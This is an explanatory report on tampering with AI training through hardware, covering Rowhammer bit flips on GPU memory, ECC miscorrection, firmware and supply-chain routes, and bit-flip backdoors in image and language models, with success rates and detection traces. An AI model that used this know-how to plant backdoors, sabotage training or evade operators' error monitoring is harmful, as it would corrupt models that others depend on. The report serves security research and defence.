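# Tampering with AI training through hardware faults, bit flips and accelerator firmware

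## How large training runs use hardware, and what a tamperer would have to achieve

Hardware tampering with AI training means deliberately altering a model during training through the machines that do the computing. The attacker corrupts a bit in memory, a circuit in a chip, or firmware (the low-level software that runs inside a device and starts before the operating system uses it), and leaves the training data and training program unchanged. The devices involved are accelerators (the processors, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, that do the arithmetic of training) and the management controllers and network cards around them.

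Some attackers might only want to sabotage training, by making the model worse or the run fail. Others might want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers have traditionally planted backdoors by poisoning the training data or editing the model's weights, according to *HAMLOCK* (2025), a paper on backdoors split between the model and the chip. A hardware attacker would have to cause a comparable change by tampering with the hardware.

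Large runs occupy many machines for weeks or months. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller run of about 70 days on 512 newer B200s. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), Fan, Narayanan and colleagues spread an NVIDIA model of two trillion parameters over 12,288 GB300s.

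### One training step

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers arranged in layers. Training adjusts them a little at every step, and Meta's learning-rate schedule for its 405-billion-parameter model spanned 1.2 million steps.

Each step begins with the forward pass. The accelerators run a batch of text through the layers, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities predicted the token that actually came next. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased. Because different accelerators have processed different text, they average their gradients. An update rule called the optimizer then uses the averaged gradients to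 change the weights. AdamW, the optimizer that Meta used, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state. From time to time the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can restart after a failure.

Most large training systems keep two copies of every weight. The forward and backward passes use a low-precision working copy, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. The optimizer updates a high-precision copy, called the master weights, from which the system makes the next working copy. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) treat the 32-bit master weights as the source of truth and save them in checkpoints. If a tamperer changes a bit in the working copy, the change disappears when the next copy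 replaces it, although that step's gradients may already carry its effect. A change to the master weights remains, so later updates build on it and the next checkpoint includes it.

### How a weight is stored, and what one flipped bit does

In a bit flip, a stored or computed 0 becomes 1, or the reverse. The harm depends almost entirely on which bit it is.

Computers write weights in a binary form of scientific notation. A common format for working weights, bfloat16, has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits. For ordinary values the number is

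±(1 + *m*/128) × 2^(*e* − 127),

where *e* is the exponent code and *m* the mantissa, both read as whole numbers. The closest that bfloat16 comes to 0.01 is 1.28125 × 2^−7, or about 0.01001. Its exponent code is therefore 120, in binary 01111000. With the exponent bits numbered from the right, starting at 0, single flips have these effects:

| Flipped bit | Exponent code afterwards | New value | Change |
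|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 120 | 0.01007 | up by 0.6% |
| Exponent bit 0 | 121 | 0.02002 | × 2 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 124 | 0.1602 | × 16 |
| Exponent bit 3 | 112 | 0.000039 | ÷ 256 |
| Exponent bit 7 (the top bit) | 248 | about 3.4 × 10^36 | × 2^128 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware errors during training, gives the general rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a value. Flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, as long as the result is finite. The top exponent bit is 0 in every value smaller than 2 in magnitude. Nearly all weights are that small, so flipping their top exponent bit produces an extremely large number, infinity or NaN (not a number).

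The master weights are stored in a 32-bit format, FP32, which has the same eight exponent bits but 23 mantissa bits. Flipping an exponent bit changes a master weight as much as a working one, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by only about one part in ten million.

Training runs keep master weights for that extra precision. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values lie about 0.00006 apart. Meta's learning rate, which roughly sets how far AdamW moves a weight in one step, fell from 0.00008 at its peak to a planned 0.0000008. Late in such a run, a typical update is about one seventy-fifth of the gap, so rounding would erase it. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) describes a speech model that lost 80% of its accuracy, in relative terms, when its optimizer updated 16-bit weights directly. Using 32-bit master weights restored the accuracy. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without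 an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, cites work on reinforcement learning of language models in which about 99% of single-step updates did not show up in the bfloat16 copy.

### How thousands of accelerators divide one model

With two bytes for the working copy, four for the master weight and eight for AdamW's two averages, each parameter takes up 14 bytes. For 405 billion parameters that makes about 5.7 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storage alone would fill 71 of them. (Some systems need less: the A.X K2 run kept its optimizer averages in 16 bits.)

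Engineers therefore divide the job in several ways at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and average their gradients. Tao and colleagues explain that every copy then applies the same update, so the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators, and pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They add expert parallelism, which places different sub-networks on different accelerators. In sharded data parallelism, each accelerator keeps only a slice of the master weights and optimizer state.

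For most of its run, Meta combined 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and up to 128-way data parallelism, for a total of up to 16,384 GPUs. Each copy of the model was spread across 128 GPUs. If Meta divided the master weights as finely as the optimizer state, each GPU held about 25 million of them, and an eight-GPU server held about 0.05% of the total. An intruder on one server could directly overwrite only that fraction. To affect the other weights, the intruder would have to act through the gradients and other results that the server sends to the rest of the cluster.

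### The layers beneath the job

Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, while most graphics and workstation cards use GDDR, a flat arrangement of separate chips. Both can use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair or report some flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined workstation cards on which the code appears to add one byte for every 16 bytes of data. The code repairs any single flip in that block and detects any two, but with three or more it may make a wrong repair without reporting an error.

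Memory ECC does not check arithmetic. If a faulty compute unit multiplies wrongly and stores the result, ECC protects the wrong number. When faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

A server has many small programmable parts besides its memory and compute units. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, which covers a single eight-GPU server, lists the motherboard's start-up code and separate firmware for the GPUs, the switches that connect them, the data-bus switches, the power supplies and the chips that check other firmware. For its GB200 racks, NVIDIA also lists network cards and data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating system.

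The host is the ordinary computer that launches the job. The server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that powers, monitors and updates it. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains that administrators can reach the BMC over the network and install firmware through it. A BMC does none of the training arithmetic, so an intruder there still needs a way to reach the accelerator or the host. In many servers, a network card or DPU gives more direct access to the values used in training, because gradients pass through it on their way to other machines.

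### Three attackers

The attacker with the least access is another user of the same machine. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) assumes an attacker who runs programs with ordinary privileges on a GPU that serves several customers in turn, and whose data share a memory bank with the victim's. This attacker can try Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly activating nearby rows. A training run that has its accelerators to itself has no such user. Large runs also use HBM, while the published attacks on graphics cards concern GDDR. *GPUBreach* (2026) excluded the sharing schemes typical of HBM server cards because nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on those cards.

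A remote intruder who has compromised firmware does not need a neighbouring account. The intruder could get in through a flaw in a BMC's network interface or with an administrator's stolen password. Firmware can also change while a model trains. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's automated maintenance included firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, and it interrupted training at least once a day. A malicious update could arrive by the same route if it got past secure boot, which runs each stage of start-up only if that stage's signature is valid.

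A supply-chain attacker tampers with equipment before it reaches the data centre, for instance by adding a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. The attacker could put the same altered part in every machine, causing a common-mode compromise, in which all the machines give the same wrong answer and comparing their outputs would not expose the error. However, the attacker has to build the malicious function into the circuit years before anyone knows which model will train on it. Firmware that the attacker can update later relaxes that limit.

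### Four tests for an attack

Whichever attacker is at work, the tampering has to pass four tests.

1. It reaches the right component. Control of a power supply or a BMC is not yet control of a weight, and on a sharded run the weight in question may sit on one accelerator among thousands.
2. It causes a chosen effect and not mere damage.
3. It lasts into the final weights. The change has to survive fresh working copies, later updates and any restart from an older checkpoint.
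4. It stays unnoticed by people who are already looking for broken machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, describe a cloud provider that has its servers perform a short training run and compares the output with known correct values.

The *HAMLOCK* prototype shows why the third test must be separate. Its hardware trojans help both to recognise the trigger and to force the wrong classification, so the same model classifies triggered inputs correctly on clean hardware. The attack threatens anyone who uses the altered chip, but the weights contain no complete backdoor, so this kind of tampering would not carry over when a model moves from the training cluster to other machines.

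Sabotage is much easier than a backdoor because many different errors can ruin a model. Lin and colleagues cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80% by flipping only the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight. A saboteur can use any vulnerable bit that happens to be in an important weight. The fourth test is harder to pass, since the operator will notice a ruined model and can go back to a checkpoint.

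A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact and also achieve a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Few combinations of changes do both. *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in models already in use, describes a mismatch between the bits an algorithm selects and the bits that can be flipped in memory. It cites a figure of only 0.05% of memory cells as vulnerable to Rowhammer, in places that differ from device to device. Hammering also flips unintended bits, which can weaken the backdoor or lower the model's accuracy. Two early methods required 84 and 12 flips in a small image classifier and a later one required only one, but that bit still has to be in a vulnerable cell. The attack is harder during training, because the weights an attacker would use to calculate the right flips keep changing, and an outsider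 may never see them.

Most of the evidence on tampering with training through hardware is indirect. The memory experiments show what an attacker can reach, but they were done on GDDR cards and outside any large training run. Most backdoor experiments alter finished models, whose weights no longer change. Mathematical work on dishonest participants in distributed training bears on how much a small, steady error could achieve, and prototype trojans show that a malicious circuit can work at laboratory scale. Vulnerability reports document ways into a BMC or network card, but usually don't show that an attacker could go on to change a weight. Fleet records come from production hardware, but the faults in them are accidental. When Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 faulty servers, the errors barely disturbed the gradient of any one step, yet the weights drifted away from those of a healthy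 server. This result bears on whether corruption can persist unnoticed, but doesn't show whether an attacker could control the drift.

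## Rowhammer experiments on graphics-card memory

Rowhammer needs less access than any other route into a training machine, because the attacker only has to run a program on it. Since 2025, researchers have used it to flip bits in several NVIDIA cards, and in 2026 they did so with ECC switched on. But all the cards in which they found flips have GDDR6 memory, while large training runs use cards with HBM.

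### How repeated activation disturbs neighbouring cells

GDDR and HBM are both forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read any data, the chip activates a whole row, copying its contents into a buffer. It must close that row before activating another in the same bank. The capacitors leak charge, so the memory controller refreshes every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6.

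*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, explains that activating a row causes slight electromagnetic interference in the rows beside it, which makes their charge leak faster. A few activations do no harm, since the next refresh restores the charge. If a program activates the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge that the chip reads the opposite value. Some cells represent a 1 with a full capacitor and others with an empty one, so flips happen both from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 1.

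The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more densely, from about 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured a minimum of about 12,300 on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They estimated that a program could activate rows in one bank up to 500,000 times between refreshes, roughly forty times that minimum.

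Manufacturers therefore build in a defence called target row refresh (TRR). The memory chip monitors for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers get past it by activating many decoy rows. The newer standards for GDDR6, DDR5 and HBM3 add refresh management, in which the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time for refreshes when a bank is busy. Hu and colleagues note that CPU memory controllers don't use this feature with DDR5.

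### How error-correcting codes repair, report and miss flips

TRR is meant to prevent flips, and ECC handles those that happen anyway. The common type of ECC is SECDED, short for "single error correction, double error detection". A small version with four data bits and four check bits shows how it works.

The data bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a stored word, and the check bits into positions 1, 2 and 4. Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The memory sets each check bit so that the positions it covers contain an even number of 1s, and a final eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. The data 1011 are therefore stored as 01100110.

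When the memory reads the word, it repeats the checks. If only one of the first seven bits has flipped, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The total number of 1s shows whether an odd or an even number of bits has flipped.

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Total of 1s | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 (sum 5) | odd | flip position 5 back | correct data, 1011 |
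| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 (sum 3) | even | report an uncorrectable error | the word is lost, but the system knows it |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 (sum 4) | odd | flip position 4 | wrong data, 1100, reported as repaired |

With two flips, the failed checks point to position 3, but the even total rules out a single flip. Flips in positions 1 and 2, or in 4 and 7, would fail the same checks, so the code cannot determine which pair to repair. With three flips, the check results are the same as for a single flip in position 4. The code therefore flips that bit, which leaves four wrong bits in a word that passes every check.

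Workstation cards apply this idea to 16-byte blocks. NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred the layout from the way errors appeared. A textbook SECDED code needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, but each block has only eight, so NVIDIA's version probably differs in some detail.

### The first flips on a graphics card

*GPUHammer* tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With error correction (ECC) off, hammering four memory banks produced eight bit flips. Hu and colleagues report that this took roughly 30 hours.

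Lin and colleagues used these flips to ruin their five image classifiers. They loaded the models with 16-bit weights and tried four of the flips on each. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and each time they shifted the model in memory so that the vulnerable cell held part of a different weight. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit. With either of these, the worst of the 50 attempts cut every model's accuracy to 0.12% or less, and one flip took ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two flips landed in the mantissa and never changed accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

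The position of a flip therefore mattered far more than the number of flips. None of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, so the team could not repeat the damage on models with 32-bit weights, the format that training runs use for master weights. The team expected a longer search to find a suitable memory cell, and later work found so many more flips that this limit is no longer very reassuring.

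### Three attacks in spring 2026

Three further attacks, none of which worked with ECC on, became public in spring 2026. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* dates the last of them to 3 April.

Hu and colleagues improved the hammering technique and found 379 flips in four banks of an RTX A6000. When they ran the *GPUHammer* code on the same banks, it produced 11. Of the 379 flips, 347 turned a 0 into a 1. That is the harmful direction for a model because the top exponent bit of nearly every weight is 0.

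They also tested 25 cards, which gives the best picture so far of how common the weakness is. Sixteen of 17 RTX A6000s had flips. Eight cards of the newer Ada generation, which the paper lists as having GDDR6X memory, had none. The vulnerable cards differed a great deal, from 233 flips per gigabyte on one to 4,051 on another. (The paper's abstract gives 129 flips per bank, which matches the average over the 16 cards; the 379 flips on the first card come to about 95 per bank.)

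Wan, Guo and colleagues reported more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, in *GeForge*. The exact count was 1,171, with another 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. *GPUBreach*, from the same Toronto laboratory as *GPUHammer*, found about 5.6 flips per bank on an RTX A6000.

Unlike the 2025 experiment, the three groups used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which are stored in its own memory and record the parts of memory that each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. Hu and colleagues and Wan and colleagues could then access the host's memory too, provided that the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can access, was off. *GPUBreach* describes a way to take over the host with the IOMMU on,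 by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusts.

A single bit flip in the page tables can let an attacker change any weight on the card with ordinary writes, so the target weight doesn't have to be in a vulnerable cell. ECC doesn't protect against these writes, because the memory computes new check bits for whatever a program writes. The attacker can also change program code. In one *GPUBreach* experiment, altering one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. The models' weights were unchanged, so inspecting them would not have revealed the tampering.

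That experiment crudely damaged finished models. Nobody in this area of research has used such access to alter a model during training, or to make a change that a user would not notice.

### GPUThor and memory with ECC on

Until mid-2026, turning on ECC stopped every known attack on GPU memory. Lin and colleagues then developed *GPUThor*, which hammers much harder than earlier methods. They tested four banks on each of four workstation cards with GDDR6: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the rates ranged from about 72,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. They extrapolated these rates from a total of about 189,000 flips in the tested banks.

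At 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, roughly one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 can flip. On the A5000, it is about one in 23,000. Both rates are well below the 0.05% of cells (one in 2,000) that *ROBBIN* cites as vulnerable. An attacker who needs one particular bit and can't move the data is very unlikely to succeed, but a saboteur has many bits to choose from. If flips fell evenly across bit positions, each gigabyte of 32-bit weights on the A6000 would have about 3,600 vulnerable top exponent bits.

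ECC would have repaired most of these flips, because they were alone in their 16-byte blocks. About 1 in 240 shared a block with another flip. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the 387 blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three. The researchers rented that card from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, so they ran the ECC test on their own A6000.

The test again covered four banks and took about a day for each. It caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and each one stopped everything running on the GPU until the researchers reset the card. They estimated that an A5000 would need a reset about every 20 minutes. In one case, three bits flipped in the same block, and the card wrongly flipped a fourth, reported a corrected error and kept running, much as in the miniature code above.

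An attacker who hammered blindly would therefore cause dozens of crashes for each silent change, although this estimate rests on a single silent change, which is too few for a reliable rate. An attacker also doesn't have to hammer blindly. Lin and colleagues found usable combinations of cells in about four days without causing crashes. At the pace of the main test, though, testing all 384 banks of one A6000 would take more than a year.

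An attacker can exploit even a detected error, because the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after a double flip and programs can use the corrupted data in that time. The team judged 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors and the one silent error suitable for corrupting page tables. Using the silent error, they took control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. A double flip could also give them control before the GPU stopped, but only with the IOMMU off.

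Those 10 milliseconds matter much less if the attacker wants to change a weight. The training job crashes with the GPU and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the flip, so the altered weight is lost. A double flip is dangerous to a training run mainly because it might give the attacker control of the host, which would continue after the crash.

| Experiment | Card (all GDDR6) | ECC | Result |
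|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer*, 2025 | RTX A6000 | off | 8 flips in four banks (16 per GB) |
| *GDDRHammer*, 2026 | RTX A6000 | off | 379 flips in four banks (758 per GB) |
| *GeForge*, 2026 | RTX 3060 | off | more than 1,100 flips |
| *GPUBreach*, 2026 | RTX A6000 | off | about 5.6 flips per bank (45 per GB) |
| *GPUThor*, 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | off | about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per GB |
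| *GPUThor*, 2026 | RTX A6000 | on | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent miscorrection in four banks |

### NVIDIA's advisories

NVIDIA learned of the first attack on 15 January 2025. According to Lin and colleagues, it confirmed the problem and recommended turning on ECC, and it published a security notice on Rowhammer in July 2025. *GPUBreach* describes the notice as suggesting that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected, not just the card in the experiment. Hopper and Blackwell include the H100s and B200s used in large training runs, though the notice is not evidence that anyone has flipped a bit in either.

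NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC was sound for the attacks known at the time, but many users had a reason to ignore it. Lin and colleagues found that ECC on an A6000 takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. The *GPUBreach* team found two cloud providers renting out A6000s and A4000s with ECC off by default. The team reported its attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

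Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about *GPUThor* on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to release another notice. Their results mean that ECC alone is no longer enough to protect GDDR6 workstation cards from Rowhammer. The researchers suggest stronger codes, or memory that counts how often each row is activated. Both require new hardware, and a stronger code would also use more storage and bandwidth.

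### What carries over to HBM and training clusters

HBM has the same basic cells and rows as GDDR, so there is no physical reason to think it is immune to Rowhammer. In laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer*, bits in HBM2, an older generation, began to flip after around 20,000 row activations. The testers used a programmable chip that controlled the memory directly. An attacker running a program on a GPU has less control, and must get past the GPU's memory controller as well as the defences inside the memory.

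Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with HBM by the time *GPUBreach* appeared in spring 2026. *GPUHammer* had found none on an A100, which uses HBM2e. Later in 2026, Lin and colleagues tried *GPUThor* on one gigabyte of memory in an A30, a smaller data-centre card with HBM2, and also found none. The H100 has not been tested, but according to the *GPUHammer* project page it is not currently affected because its HBM3 has on-die ECC, error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single flips. The experiments also give no positive result for Blackwell accelerators.

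The failure to flip bits on the A100 and A30 is weak evidence that they are safe. The researchers had developed their methods on GDDR6, and HBM may have different defences that another method could defeat. On-die ECC could also have corrected flips before the testers saw them, which would mean the cells were vulnerable. Low counts can be misleading too. The published figure for the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,000 in about a year, though the hardware had not changed.

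On-die ECC would make an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out, since three or more flips in one block can still defeat it. Lin and colleagues point to successful attacks on DDR5 computer memory with on-die ECC. In the A100 and later server GPUs, an uncorrectable error doesn't necessarily stop every program on the card, but these GPUs still rely on SECDED-level protection, so they too might treat a triple flip as a correctable error.

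Companies run large training jobs on dedicated accelerators, which gives stronger protection for now because no other user shares the hardware. For shared clouds, Lin and colleagues describe two arrangements that keep customers' data in separate memory banks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode assigns each GPU to a single customer.

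A private cluster could still face attacks on page tables, because these don't need a second customer. They start with an ordinary program on the victim's own machine, so they could come from an employee with a restricted account or a tampered software package. If such an attack worked on HBM, the attacker would use the bit flip to gain administrator powers on that server. In a sharded run, those powers would still give direct access to only a small slice of the weights.

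### Error logs and resets

Hammering leaves traces, mostly in records that a data centre already keeps. NVIDIA cards count corrected errors, and even an ordinary user can read the total. An uncorrectable error stops the job, and the driver logs which byte failed. At the next reset, the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. The cards in these experiments have eight spare rows per bank. The ninth uncorrectable error in a bank makes the GPU eligible for replacement as defective, and Lin and colleagues reached that point on their A6000 within 18 hours.

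In a large run these crashes would be easy to notice, because the accelerators run in sync and the loss of one usually interrupts the others. After a few failures, engineers would take the card out of the cluster and test it. The attacker would then lose access to the card, and the map of its vulnerable cells would be useless on any other.

On the tested cards, the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stopped rising. When error correction miscorrects three flipped bits, the card counts it as a successful repair and doesn't retire a row. An operator who watches only for crashes would miss this, but a sudden rise in corrected errors might reveal the hammering that led up to it.

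The logs record errors but not their cause. Engineers who find many memory errors on a card will normally assume it is faulty and replace it. An attacker might therefore go unidentified, but would have trouble staying on one card long enough to make a series of precise changes. The logs are much less of a threat to an attacker who needs only one undetected bit flip to gain control of the host.

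## Experiments that add backdoors to finished models by flipping bits

Adding a backdoor requires changing particular bits, and most research on this uses finished models. In the usual setting, the attacker runs an ordinary program on a server that is answering requests with a trained model, and alters the copy of the weights in memory.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The altered model has to obey the trigger and still answer ordinary inputs correctly. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, combine these two goals in a single quantity, which the attacker tries to make small:

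Σᵢ [(1 − α) · ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ + Δθ), yᵢ) + α · ℓ(f(xᵢ + Δx, θ + Δθ), ỹ)]

Here *f* is the model, θ its original weights and Δθ the change that the flips make. Each *x*ᵢ is a test image with the correct label *y*ᵢ. The trigger Δx is typically a small patch of pixels, and ỹ is the label that the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives a high probability to the label it is compared with. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two goals, and Tol and colleagues used 0.5.

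Suppose the original model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on a clean image, and gives the attacker's label 1% when the image carries the patch. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the two losses are 0.05 and 4.61, with an average of 2.33. If the flips change the probabilities to 90% and 92%, the average falls to 0.09. The model is now slightly worse on the clean image and assigns the attacker's label to the patched one.

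The limits on Δθ make the attack difficult. Ordinary training can adjust every weight by a small amount, but a bit flip changes one weight by a fixed amount. Many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, multiplied by a scale factor. Flipping a bit changes the integer by 1, 2, 4 or another power of two up to 128. The attacker can make only a few flips, and each must be in a memory cell that can be flipped. Choosing the trigger and the flips together reduces the number of flips needed, because the trigger can be fitted to the altered weights.

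### From 84 flips to one

Ahmed (2024), in *Deep TROJ*, describes Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT), from 2020, as the first attack to insert a backdoor into a model after training. *ROBBIN* reports that TBT takes 84 bit flips and that ProFlip, an attack from 2021, takes 12. Both figures are for ResNet-20, a small image classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Both attacks were simulations that assumed an attacker could flip any bit.

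Tol and colleagues checked that assumption on real memory. In 128 megabytes of DDR3, they found that only 0.036% of the cells could flip. Computers handle memory in pages of four kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, and an attacker can try to get each page of weights loaded into a physical page with a weak cell in the right position. Tol and colleagues calculated that the 128 megabytes would almost certainly contain a suitable page if the attacker needed one particular flip. With two flips in the same page, the chance was 3%, and with three it was 0.003%. (The calculation assumed 34 weak cells per page. The average in that memory was about 12, which would reduce the chance for two flips to about 0.4%.)

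TBT puts all its flips in the model's last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits into a single page. Tol and colleagues designed their own attack, *Don't Knock*, to need at most one flip per page. They then compared how several methods performed with all their planned flips and with only the flips that the memory could produce:

| Method | Flips planned | Attack success in software | Flips possible in memory | Attack success with those flips |
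|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 2,238 | 97.1% | 1 | 2.9% |
| TBT | 44 | 95.4% | 1 | 4.7% |
| *Don't Knock* | 10 | 94.6% | 10 | 92.7% |

The TBT row comes from their own run of the method, which needed fewer flips than the 84 in *ROBBIN*. The *Don't Knock* attack changed 10 of the model's 2.2 million bits. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.8% to 89.0% on real memory, compared with 91.2% after the attack in software.

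Larger models needed many more flips. ResNet-18 took 99, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, took 1,475. The attack on ResNet-50 also lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 68.9%, a drop that an operator who tested the model would probably notice.

In 2025, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues) reduced the number of bit flips needed to one with OneFlip, an attack on models with full-precision weights. Across four image datasets and several model designs, it succeeded on an average of 99.6% of triggered inputs and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. Full precision helps the attacker because flipping an exponent bit can change a weight far more than any flip in an 8-bit integer can. But *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* claims a one-flip backdoor for models with low-precision weights.

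*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, 2023) describes an attacker who also shapes the model during training, before releasing it, so that flipping one bit later is enough, on average, to make it malicious.

### The bits an attacker wants and the bits a chip can flip

Hammering also causes unintended flips, so an attack that needs only a few flips may still be difficult. Tol and colleagues reduced the unintended flips to about four per target page by hammering less aggressively. They considered the remaining flips mostly harmless because their models had 8-bit weights.

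*ROBBIN* examined the problem on DDR4 memory modules from three manufacturers. On the least vulnerable module, 7.1% of pages contained weak cells, compared with 36.7% and 60.9% on the others. The paper repeated the OneFlip and *Don't Knock* attacks on all three modules and included the effects of both intended and unintended flips.

OneFlip lowered clean accuracy on VGG-16, a larger image classifier, from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the memory module. On ResNet-20, the attack still worked well on the least vulnerable module, but on the most vulnerable one it succeeded on only 66.7% of triggered images and left clean accuracy at 64.2%. OneFlip relies on precise changes, so it did worse on more vulnerable memory, where each intended flip came with more accidental ones.

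*Don't Knock* reports the same problem on a larger scale. For VGG-16 on one module, Tol and colleagues planned one flip in each of 112 pages, but the hammering produced 3,409 flips, about 30 for every one intended. Clean accuracy stayed at around 92%, as they would have expected with 8-bit weights, but the backdoor worked only about 63% of the time.

The *ROBBIN* attack accounts for a chip's unintended flips when designing the backdoor. It reached about 90% success on all three modules, while clean accuracy on ResNet-20 fell from about 90% to about 85%. It used 70 to 86 flips on the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 on the 8-bit VGG-16. ROBBIN is more realistic than OneFlip but used more flips, so the fall from 84 flips to one is a poor measure of how practical these attacks have become. ROBBIN also needed a detailed map of one particular memory module.

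The success rates also overstate the effect of the flips. In *ROBBIN*, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the image, which the attacker optimises to favour the target label. Without any flips, the patch made the 8-bit ResNet-20 assign that label to 62% of images and the 32-bit version to 49%. The flips raised those rates to 95% and 90% on the module where the researchers made this comparison. The gain is substantial, but anyone who could add the patch to an image could have achieved much of the effect without flipping bits.

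### Attacks on language models

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found that flipping a single bit is often enough to wreck a language model. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. With weights in bfloat16, the models answered 53 to 77% of the questions correctly before the flip and none afterward. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would not have found it.

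Random guessing would score 25% on this test. A score of zero means the model has stopped giving usable answers, so this kind of sabotage is very easy to notice. Guo and colleagues made the change in software in their main experiments. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they found 52 bits that could each lower the score below guessing when flipped alone. There may be others, because they tested only a shortlist of candidates. If 0.05% of memory cells can flip, any one placement of the model in memory has about a 3% chance of putting at least one of those 52 bits in such a cell.

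The same team later tried to control what the model said. In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan chose false answers to two questions, who the first president of the United States was and what the world's highest mountain is. Flipping between 3 and 14 bits made three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters give those answers. Plausible false answers took fewer flips. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, took one flip, while making it give an unrelated Japanese first name took eight. When the team chose unrelated answers to both questions, the attack took 32 flips, and the model became worse at other tasks.

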